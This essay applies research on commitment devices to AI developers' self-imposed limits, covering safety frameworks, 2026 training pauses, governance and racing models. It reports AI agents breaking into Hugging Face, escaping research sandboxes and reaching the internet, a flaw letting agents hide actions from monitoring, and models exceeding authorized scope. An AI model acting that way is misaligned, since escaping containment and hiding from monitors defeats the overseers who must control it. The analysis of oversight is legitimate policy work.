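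In the smoking experiment, people knew the date of the six-month test weeks in advance and could pass by not smoking for a few days, so Giné and colleagues rely more on a surprise test at 12 months, when no contract money was at stake. But in the largest round of the experiment, about 18% of the people who had declined the contract and took the surprise test passed it, compared with 14% of the control group. These people had made no deposit, so a deposit cannot explain the difference. It may be chance, or, as Giné and colleagues suggest, the offer alone may have prompted some people to try to quit. Giné's co-authors, Karlan and Zinman, had an interest in a favourable result, because Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

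John's comparison of the two savings products shows that a device's effect depends heavily on which action it restrains. Offering the instalment contract increased savings nearly three times as much as offering the lock. The lock prevented withdrawals but did not require further deposits, and 79% of the clients who chose it made none after the first.

### Why so many people broke their commitments

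Most of the clients in John's experiment who signed the instalment contract lost money on it. They paid penalties of between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Four in five had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed, which fits the theory that people underestimate how large a penalty they need.

Most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. Bad luck, such as losing a job, is another possible explanation for the defaults, but it fits this pattern poorly because random misfortunes would have led people to default at various points in their plans. The clients' response to the bank's later offer of a second round also suggested to John that many had joined by mistake.

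To test whether self-knowledge made a difference, John asked people before the experiment to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same amounts in one month and two. She classed people as present-biased if they were less patient in the first choice than in the second. She also asked them to imagine winning ten free restaurant evenings, valid for two years, and say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. The gap between the two numbers measured how much temptation they expected. Among present-biased people, those who expected more temptation were less likely to sign the contract, but those who signed chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

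Her model predicts this, but the measures are crude. Only about 17% of people counted as present-biased, and how much temptation people expected was unrelated to whether they were present-biased. *When Commitment Fails* (2014), a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which helped run the experiment, also concludes that clients overestimated their self-control and chose penalties too low to discipline them.

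Breaking a commitment does not always leave people worse off. Several of the smokers who failed the test said they had spent less on cigarettes, and a failed attempt may make a later one more likely to succeed. Those who failed had made an average of 7 deposits, compared with 21 among those who passed, so they had less to lose. But the savers who stopped right after the opening deposit paid the penalty and had saved almost nothing.

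High stakes and modest goals seem to help. John's review of earlier research includes an experiment in which data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their pay for the day if they missed a target, with no reward for meeting it. The experimenters fixed the penalty, and the workers set themselves cautious targets. Of those who chose the contract, 97% met their target. In her model, an outsider can help by setting a minimum penalty, provided it is high enough either to make people meet their goal or to deter those who would fail from signing up. A minimum that does neither only increases what people lose when they fail, and the bank's minimum of 150 pesos may have been too low in this way.

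### Whether demand for commitment shows self-knowledge

People may ask for a restraint because they understand their own weakness or because a friendly salesperson suggested it. Ashraf and colleagues found some support for the first explanation. Women whose answers to questions about money showed a preference reversal were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the locked account. For men, the difference was under 5 points and not significant. Some clients may also have wanted to keep their savings from relatives, a motive unrelated to present bias.

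*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports a sharper test using gym attendance. Many participants accepted contracts that penalized them for going too rarely, and these contracts increased exercise. The researchers also offered contracts that penalized participants for going too often. About half of the people who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. It is hard to see what weakness both contracts could correct, so much of the demand was probably confusion or a habit of saying yes. Giving some participants information that made them more aware of their inconsistency reduced their demand for the contracts. Similarly, the people in John's experiment who best understood their weakness were the most wary of signing.

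This weakens a common argument for commitment devices, that people who volunteer for a restraint must know they need it. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering their contracts left consumers worse off overall, even though the contracts increased exercise. They calculate that paying people a small amount for each gym visit would have produced the same increase more efficiently.

### From individuals to companies and states

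The failure rates in these experiments are weak evidence of how often an AI developer or a legislature would break a commitment. No experiment has randomly assigned companies or states to bind themselves, and companies and states differ from savers in ways that could make binding either easier or harder.

A company has lawyers, written procedures and staff whose job is to foresee problems, so it may misjudge itself less than a person who signs a contract on the doorstep. But the people who made the company's commitment may have left by the time it is tempted to break it, and their successors may never have shared the original purpose. Evidence about present bias cannot predict how often successors will abandon a commitment for that reason, because doing so would not be weakness of will.

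Unlike savers who lock away their money, a developer that holds back a model may also lose customers to its rivals. If it holds back in return for their restraint, they have to believe that it will keep its word, whereas a money box can work even if only the saver and the bank know about it. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall*, a game theory paper, that a commitment between parties is valuable only if it is credible.

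The experiments also relied on an enforcer that the participants could not influence. A bank can take 150 pesos from a client's account even if the client objects, but a large developer can lobby the agency that is supposed to penalize it, and a national legislature has no enforcer above it. The lesson about penalty size is more likely to carry over, because it does not depend on present bias. Any decision-maker, including a company, has a reason to break a rule if it gains more from doing so than it loses to the penalty.

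### Commitment against flexibility

Even an unbreakable rule has a drawback, because circumstances change. Schelling wrote about women who ask their doctor, before giving birth, to withhold anaesthetic even if they later beg for it. The later request may come from a moment of weakness, but it may also come from having learned how much the birth hurts.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), by Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, models this problem using a person who expects to be tempted to overspend but may also have a real need for money that no outsider can verify. John reports that the best contract requires a minimum amount of saving in each period. People can save more than the minimum, depending on their circumstances, but not less. A waiting period for AI models is similar, since a developer may wait longer than the rule requires but not for less time.

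A rule may do better if an outsider can verify the need. Suppose a release usually does the harm of 14 from the earlier example, for a net value of −4, but with probability p does harm of only 4, for a net value of +6. A decision-maker with a β of 0.6 releases in both cases, because on the day release seems worth 1.6 in the bad case and 7.6 in the good one. Leaving the decision to them is therefore worth 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4, on average. A flat ban is worth 0, so it is better than discretion only if p is below 0.4.

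An exit condition that reliably distinguishes the two cases allows the good releases and blocks the bad ones. Its value is 6p minus the cost of checking.

| Probability of the good case | Discretion | Flat ban | Exit condition, before the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 |

When p is 0.2, the exit condition is the best option if checking costs less than 1.2. When p is 0.6, the exit condition is better than discretion only if checking costs less than 1.6. A reliable check is worth the most when p is 0.4, where the choice between a ban and discretion is closest. If p is 0.2 and the check wrongly clears more than three in eight bad cases, a flat ban is better even if the check is free.

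A moderate penalty can sometimes prevent release in the bad case while still allowing it in the good one, without an inspector. An immediate penalty of 2 does this here. In the good case, the advantage on the day is 7.6, so the decision-maker still releases, and the penalty reduces their gain from 6 to 4. The arrangement is therefore worth 4p to them on average. A penalty of 8 would prevent release in both cases, which amounts to a flat ban.

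This works only if the decision-maker can tell which case it is and will suffer the harm. If the harm falls on strangers, a firm that counts only its own profit gains 10 from release in both cases, so a fixed penalty will stop both releases or neither. Where AI deployment endangers outsiders, someone has to check the facts or make the firm's penalty depend on the harm.

### What a device needs in order to work

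People have to choose a restraint before the temptation arrives. John had clients in her experiment sign the contract a week before they paid anything, so that the cost would not sway their decision. The delay also gave them time to back out, and 45 of the 159 people who signed the instalment contract never made the opening deposit. A restraint chosen in advance should therefore also take effect before the temptation arrives.

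A commitment device works only if undoing it is harder or more expensive than the person thinks worthwhile at that moment. The locked money boxes in the first savings experiment were easy to break open, and Ashraf and colleagues considered them mainly a psychological barrier. Money already in the bank was much harder to reach.

Someone also has to be able to detect a breach. This was easy with the instalment contract, because the bank ticked off each payment on a card and a client who was three payments behind was in default. The smokers' contract was harder to enforce, because a urine test reveals only recent smoking and clients knew when it was coming. Even a simple rule can have a loophole. Ashraf and colleagues point out that clients who had locked their savings until the balance reached a certain amount could have borrowed the missing money from a friend for five minutes and then withdrawn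 everything, though the study found no sign that anyone did.

Finally, the restraint has to end or give way for good reasons, but not merely because the person wants it to. Both savings experiments let clients withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area, and nobody used these exits in the first six months of either. This is weak evidence that exceptions need not become loopholes, since the sums were small and six months is a short time. In the first experiment, the evidence for an early withdrawal had to come from a hospital or a local official, not from the client. An exit condition for an AI model would lose this protection if the developer that wanted to release the model also produced and judged the evidence that it was safe.

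## Limits that AI developers place on themselves

A developer can write its exit conditions before it has a dangerous model, when it has less to gain from lenient ones. This is the idea behind frontier safety frameworks, in which companies publish the safeguards they will require at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

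### How a frontier safety framework is meant to work

The developer starts with a serious harm, such as a biological attack, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that harm much more likely. In 2025 Anthropic set its threshold for this harm at the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use a biological weapon. The developer then tests each new model, for instance by comparing how well people plan the work with the model's help and with only the internet. Because these tests are imprecise, a developer may treat a model as over the threshold once it can no longer rule out that the model has crossed it.

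A model over the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some make misuse harder. Classifiers, for example, are smaller AI systems that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to withhold the model from the public, keep staff from using it, or stop its training, depending on the framework and the danger.

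In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for biological weapons in its safety policy, so it released the model with a stricter set of safeguards known as AI Safety Level 3. Eight days earlier, it had amended the policy so that security at this level no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company may have had good reasons, since a determined employee is very hard to stop. But it relaxed the requirement just before having to meet it, which it could not have done if the change had needed an outsider's consent.

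Developers need a way to amend their frameworks because they learn more about the risks as models improve. Under early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board had to consult the trustees but did not need their agreement. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, senior managers decide, and a board committee oversees them.

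### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the original RSP to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, added a broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk publicly and pressed the American government to act.

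Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the general commitment to pause. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from what the company will do itself. Anthropic's own part consists largely of a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and sometimes go to external reviewers. A separate appendix covers competitors. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario about a future pause, quotes it as requiring Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" while it has a lead. The delay ends when Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or when its lead runs out. Semafor also reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

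Suppose a company needs w weeks to finish its safeguards and is l weeks ahead of its nearest rival. Under a plain pause commitment, it waits w weeks. Under a lead condition, which requires it to pause only while it is ahead, it waits w or l weeks, whichever is shorter.

| Weeks needed for safeguards | Lead in weeks | Wait under a plain pause commitment | Wait under the lead condition |
|---|---|---|---|
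| 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The lead condition makes no difference when the safeguards are nearly ready. If they need 20 weeks and the company's lead is 8 weeks, the company may go ahead 12 weeks before they are ready. A company in second place never has to wait. If every developer adopted this condition, only the leader would have to wait, and only until the next company caught up. The limit is even looser in practice because Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is and whether it is significant.

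Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The staff member who led the rewrite explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that they had pushed for the change for about a year and felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. They also conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the RSP was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

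Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally or had only given that impression. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said developers would delay deployment or development if they needed time to put safeguards in place. The commenter granted that this did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to read it as applying only if other developers delayed too. The written exceptions support Anthropic's side, at least from 2024 onwards. But a commitment with an exception for reckless rivals differs from one that lapses whenever rivals are close, and a reader of the 2023 text could fairly have expected the company to stop.

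Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This suggests that concern for its reputation was not enough to enforce the commitment. The company did lose goodwill. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Their main complaint was about recursive self-improvement, though, so the lost goodwill may not have been a response to the rewritten policy.

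The commitment may still have done some good before it ended. GovAI notes that companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Legislators could borrow a practice that companies had already tried, whether or not those companies would have kept to it under pressure.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Some revisions strengthened outside scrutiny. Anthropic says that under version 3.2, from April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists changes to the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. New evidence can justify raising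 or lowering a threshold, but a company that can change a threshold alone can always avoid crossing it.

The roadmap goals are easier to check, though missing one would not stop a release. In February, for example, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for bypassing its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone who had taken part in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

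### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also has an escape clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

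OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic's lead condition requires only that a rival be close behind. OpenAI must also announce an adjustment, which gives outsiders a chance to object. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and either clause lets a careful company loosen its rules because of a careless competitor. A company that worries about this has a reason to seek common limits for all developers.

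### What OpenAI held back in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, KTVU reports. In August, OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model improves by having its attempts scored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

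The second pause began in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and others found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

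The September pause was therefore useful, and it also protected people outside OpenAI because one of the flaws repaired was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. But OpenAI alone decided that it had done enough, and it disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. The review found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

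OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure, and it was arguing for shared standards, a case that a high cost would strengthen. The pause also lasted only eleven days, which is short even in this industry. The cost could still have been real, because nobody at OpenAI knew in advance how long the repairs would take.

On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, said that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This decision probably cost OpenAI more than either training pause, because it had already paid to develop the model and postponed its launch indefinitely.

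### What Anthropic held back in 2026

Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause followed two incidents that the company reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorized actions by a model called Claude Mythos 5.

By November Anthropic had several limits in place at once, and some news reports confused them. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for instance, describes this as a delay to the public release of the latest model. Anthropic put a separate hold on general releases because its misuse classifiers, in Amodei's words, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It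 also limited the internal use of one model, which gave it time for further tests and stronger monitoring.

The pretraining delay was the only one of these limits not prompted by a specific problem. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the time to set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, from building models to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. These transfers may restrain the company more than the delay does, because Anthropic can end the delay in a day but would take longer to move the staff back and rebuild its old teams.

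The 14-day wait does not apply to safety and security work, for which Anthropic's staff can use the new model from the first day. Amodei regards the company's other voluntary steps, like the wait, as experiments, according to *AI*, a post in Parekh's technology newsletter (Parekh, 2026). Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI objects that even the longer wait Amodei wants in law is "too fast" and would not stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

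| Limit | Trigger | Length | Cost to the company | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Attack on Hugging Face by its agents | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Delayed training | Better security, as judged by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September training pause | Research model reached the internet | 11 days | "Real competitive cost", in its own words | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards |
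| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model strayed beyond its authorized scope | Open-ended | A planned October release | More reliable behaviour, by implication |
| Anthropic's hold on frontier releases | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Open-ended | "Costly delays", in its own words | Classifiers that meet its standard |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None, a precaution | At least six weeks | Part of any lead over rivals | Satisfactory progress by January |
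| Anthropic's waiting period | End of training for a model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Slower research on later models | Passage of time |

In every case, the company that set the limit could also lift it. Only the waiting period ends on a fixed date, so managers who wanted to cut it short would have to break it openly, at least in front of their own staff. They could end the other limits by concluding that the work had gone well. But because the date is fixed, Anthropic can also start using the model on the fifteenth day even if its tests have gone badly, unless another rule prevents it.

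### Releases after the calls to slow down

Both companies kept releasing models. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after saying it was slowing down. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions updates to Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, in the months before the November announcement.

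The calls could still be sincere despite these releases, since Amodei has always rejected a full pause and a developer can release one model while delaying a more dangerous one. But the releases show how much commercial activity the limits left untouched. Customers still got new models, so the companies faced less pressure to abandon their restraint than if they had released nothing for six months.

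### Who could overrule the managers

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such companies must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law protects directors who hold back a product at shareholders' expense but does not require them to do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and courts accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it.

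Anthropic's flotation may have made such lawsuits easier to bring. Shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares to sue, whereas in a listed one shares worth $2 million are enough. Anthropic's market value has settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News, so a 2% stake would cost about $26 billion. Investors with much smaller stakes can now sue to hold the company to its public purpose, though they would still have to overcome the deference to directors.

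The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic explained that the trustees would in time choose a majority of its directors. They could then replace directors who ignored the company's purpose, which might be enough to deter managers from ignoring it. But the trustees cannot veto a release themselves, and replacing directors takes longer than launching a model. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust restrains managers better than it restrains shareholders who act together.

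At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee would keep its authority to require safeguards, including halting a release. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must also put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns. OpenAI would find these terms harder to drop than its Preparedness Framework, because state officials could object.

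OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about relying on formal powers. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom had a financial stake in its success, threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. A committee that halted a popular release could face the same kind of revolt, although the OpenAI dispute was not about a particular model.

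Embedded evaluators have access to a developer's models but no authority over its decisions. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They can notice if the company breaks its own rules, which outsiders usually can't, and managers may behave better if they know that someone is watching. But the evaluators cannot stop a training run, and Anthropic was not required to invite them. Amodei wants legislation that would make such access compulsory and let government or licensed testers block dangerous models.

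Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% at the opening of trading when it announced the delay, less than two weeks after its flotation, according to Nolan, though shareholders might have been expected to object. The shares had dipped below the offer price of $83 the week before, Parekh notes, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. Investors may also have thought that the delay would reduce the risk of a disaster or help Anthropic to shape future laws. One morning's trading doesn't show how they would respond to a pause that lost the company a year's revenue. The fictional scenario about a longer pause imagines Anthropic losing perhaps $2 billion of market value a day. That figure is a guess, but during a longer pause the managers would face far more pressure to find that the danger had passed.

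### How companies kept an earlier set of pledges

Companies' record on voluntary pledges gives some idea of how they behave without enforcement. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including outside testing of models and protection of model weights, and 16 companies had signed by the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

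OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the scores covered only what companies had disclosed, a company with good security could score zero if it kept its measures private. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing every security measure would help attackers. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing is protecting its weights, and a company has little reason to spend money on keeping a pledge that nobody can check.

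These scores are now historical and concern much vaguer promises than Anthropic's 14-day wait. They are a better guide to how companies treat pledges when the companies can decide what counts as compliance.

### Binding rules or discretion

Most of the restraint developers showed in 2026 was discretionary, and OpenAI used its discretion well at least twice. Its September pause uncovered real weaknesses, and it gave up a planned launch when GPT-6.1 Astra behaved badly in tests. Neither decision shows that the company would have had to hold back if its managers had wanted to proceed. The same is true of Anthropic's hold on releases until its classifiers improve. Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to judge, because it had no trigger and its benefits will depend on how the company uses the time.

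The frontier safety frameworks look more like rules, since developers write them in advance and publish them, but changing them has too few consequences for the developers. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment through its own procedure, without a court case or any clear financial loss, and OpenAI's framework specifies circumstances in which the company may relax its requirements. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic activated part of the RSP shortly before its flotation. So the policy can still lead Anthropic to act, even though the company can rewrite it.

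The power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release is the strongest candidate for a binding rule. Managers who want to launch cannot simply remove that power, and agreements with two states back it. It would bind in practice only if the committee used it against the managers' wishes and its decision held, which the events of 2023 make uncertain.

Anthropic could make its 14-day wait binding before Congress acts. It could sign a contract with an independent body that requires a large payment if it uses a model before the wait ends, and let the embedded evaluators report a breach without its permission. It could also require the trustees' consent before it shortens the wait or weakens the RSP. Each step would add little burden if the company already intends to keep its word. Rivals would not be bound, so a less careful one might overtake it, but that risk is much smaller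 with a two-week wait than with an open-ended pause.

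## Agreements among rival developers and states

A developer that wants to delay a release may still go ahead, because the value of waiting depends on what its rivals do. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that while one company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. All the companies could believe that a slowdown would be safer and still refuse to go first.

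### The racing game

Suppose two firms have each built a powerful model that needs more testing. Each decides whether to hold its model back or release it, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a firm, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 for B |
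| Firm A releases | 4 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Releasing is better for A in both cases, so game theorists call it A's dominant strategy. B is in the same position, so both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

If the firms agree to wait, and any firm that releases is certain to pay a penalty of 2, then releasing brings 2 instead of 4 if the other firm waits, and −1 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Waiting still brings 3 or 0 in those two cases, so waiting is now the dominant strategy and neither firm pays the penalty.

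In practice, inspectors miss some breaches. If they catch a breach with probability q and the penalty is P, a firm that releases while its rival holds back has an expected payoff of 4 − qP. To deter the firm, qP has to be more than 1. A penalty of 2 is enough only if inspectors catch more than half of all breaches. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, which is more than twice the payoff of 4 that the firm would get from an undetected release.

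Some agreements lapse as soon as one party breaks them, and the others can then release their AI systems without a penalty. Under such an agreement, each firm wants to wait only if it expects its rivals to wait. It is stable for every firm to wait, but also for every firm to release, and a false rumour that a rival is about to launch could be enough to end the agreement. Checks therefore have to assure firms that their rivals are complying, as well as catch violations.

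Rivals that face the same choice with every new model can sometimes restrain each other without a contract, because each can threaten to release every model from then on if the other releases one. Let d be the weight a firm gives to each round compared with the one before. Waiting in every round is worth 3/(1 − d), while releasing now and racing in every later round is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Waiting is better if d is above one-third, so even fairly impatient firms could keep to the arrangement. But the threat works only if later rounds matter. It would be weakest when the danger was greatest, because a firm that expects recursive self-improvement to put it permanently ahead has little to fear from retaliation.

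### Two models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a richer model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds a rival winning.

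If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level will be its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. Adding more teams can also raise the chance of disaster.

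"Racing to the Precipice", which models competing AI teams, finds that teams tend to take more risks when they know more about their own and one another's capabilities. Publishing how powerful each developer's models are could therefore make a race worse if no rule limits it. An agreement depends on a different kind of information, namely evidence that rivals are keeping to its limits.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines when penalties help. In its model, two teams race over many rounds towards a large prize. A careful team loses some of its payoff in each round and moves at speed 1. A reckless team avoids that loss and moves at a higher speed s, but if it wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

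The teams' best choice depends on the probability of that disaster. If s is 1.5, two reckless teams reach the prize in two-thirds of the time two safe teams would take, so the risk is worth it to them as long as the probability is below one-third.

| Probability of disaster for a reckless winner (s = 1.5) | Best for the two teams together | What spreads without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Recklessness | Recklessness |
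| 33% to 78% | Care | Recklessness |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

Intervention is needed only in the middle range of risk. In a model of how strategies spread among 100 players, the players tended to copy whoever was doing best and could punish a reckless opponent by slowing it down. When punishment was effective and placed little burden on the punisher, careful play also became common across much of the lowest range, where the players would have been better off moving fast. Penalties on all risk-taking therefore reduced welfare when the risk was low. To avoid this, a regulator would need to know the risk in advance, which is hard with a new technology.

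Han and colleagues propose letting teams choose whether to pledge to be careful. A pledge takes effect only if both teams make it, and only teams that pledge and then cheat are punished. Teams that openly refuse go unpunished, but they gain no head start because a team that has offered to pledge will not be careful when it faces one that refused. In the model, most teams refuse and race when the risk is low, and most pledge and keep their word when the risk is in the lower part of the middle range. When punishment is inefficient, some teams pledge and cheat. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

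This argument for voluntary agreements with real penalties leaves out the public. In the model, a disaster harms only the reckless team, so welfare means the teams' welfare. If a disaster could also kill people outside the teams, penalties on all risk-taking might be justified even if a disaster were very unlikely. The model also assumes that teams can see what their rivals did in the previous round.

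OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved the right to relax their safeguards in response to less careful rivals, much like the teams that race against anyone who refuses to pledge. Such clauses can encourage rivals to join an agreement, but if the rivals stay out, the race goes ahead and everyone else bears the consequences.

### What the proposals of 2026 would commit anyone to

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they made no commitments themselves. The letter is meant to preserve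 option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

Amodei's September essay went further and proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk.

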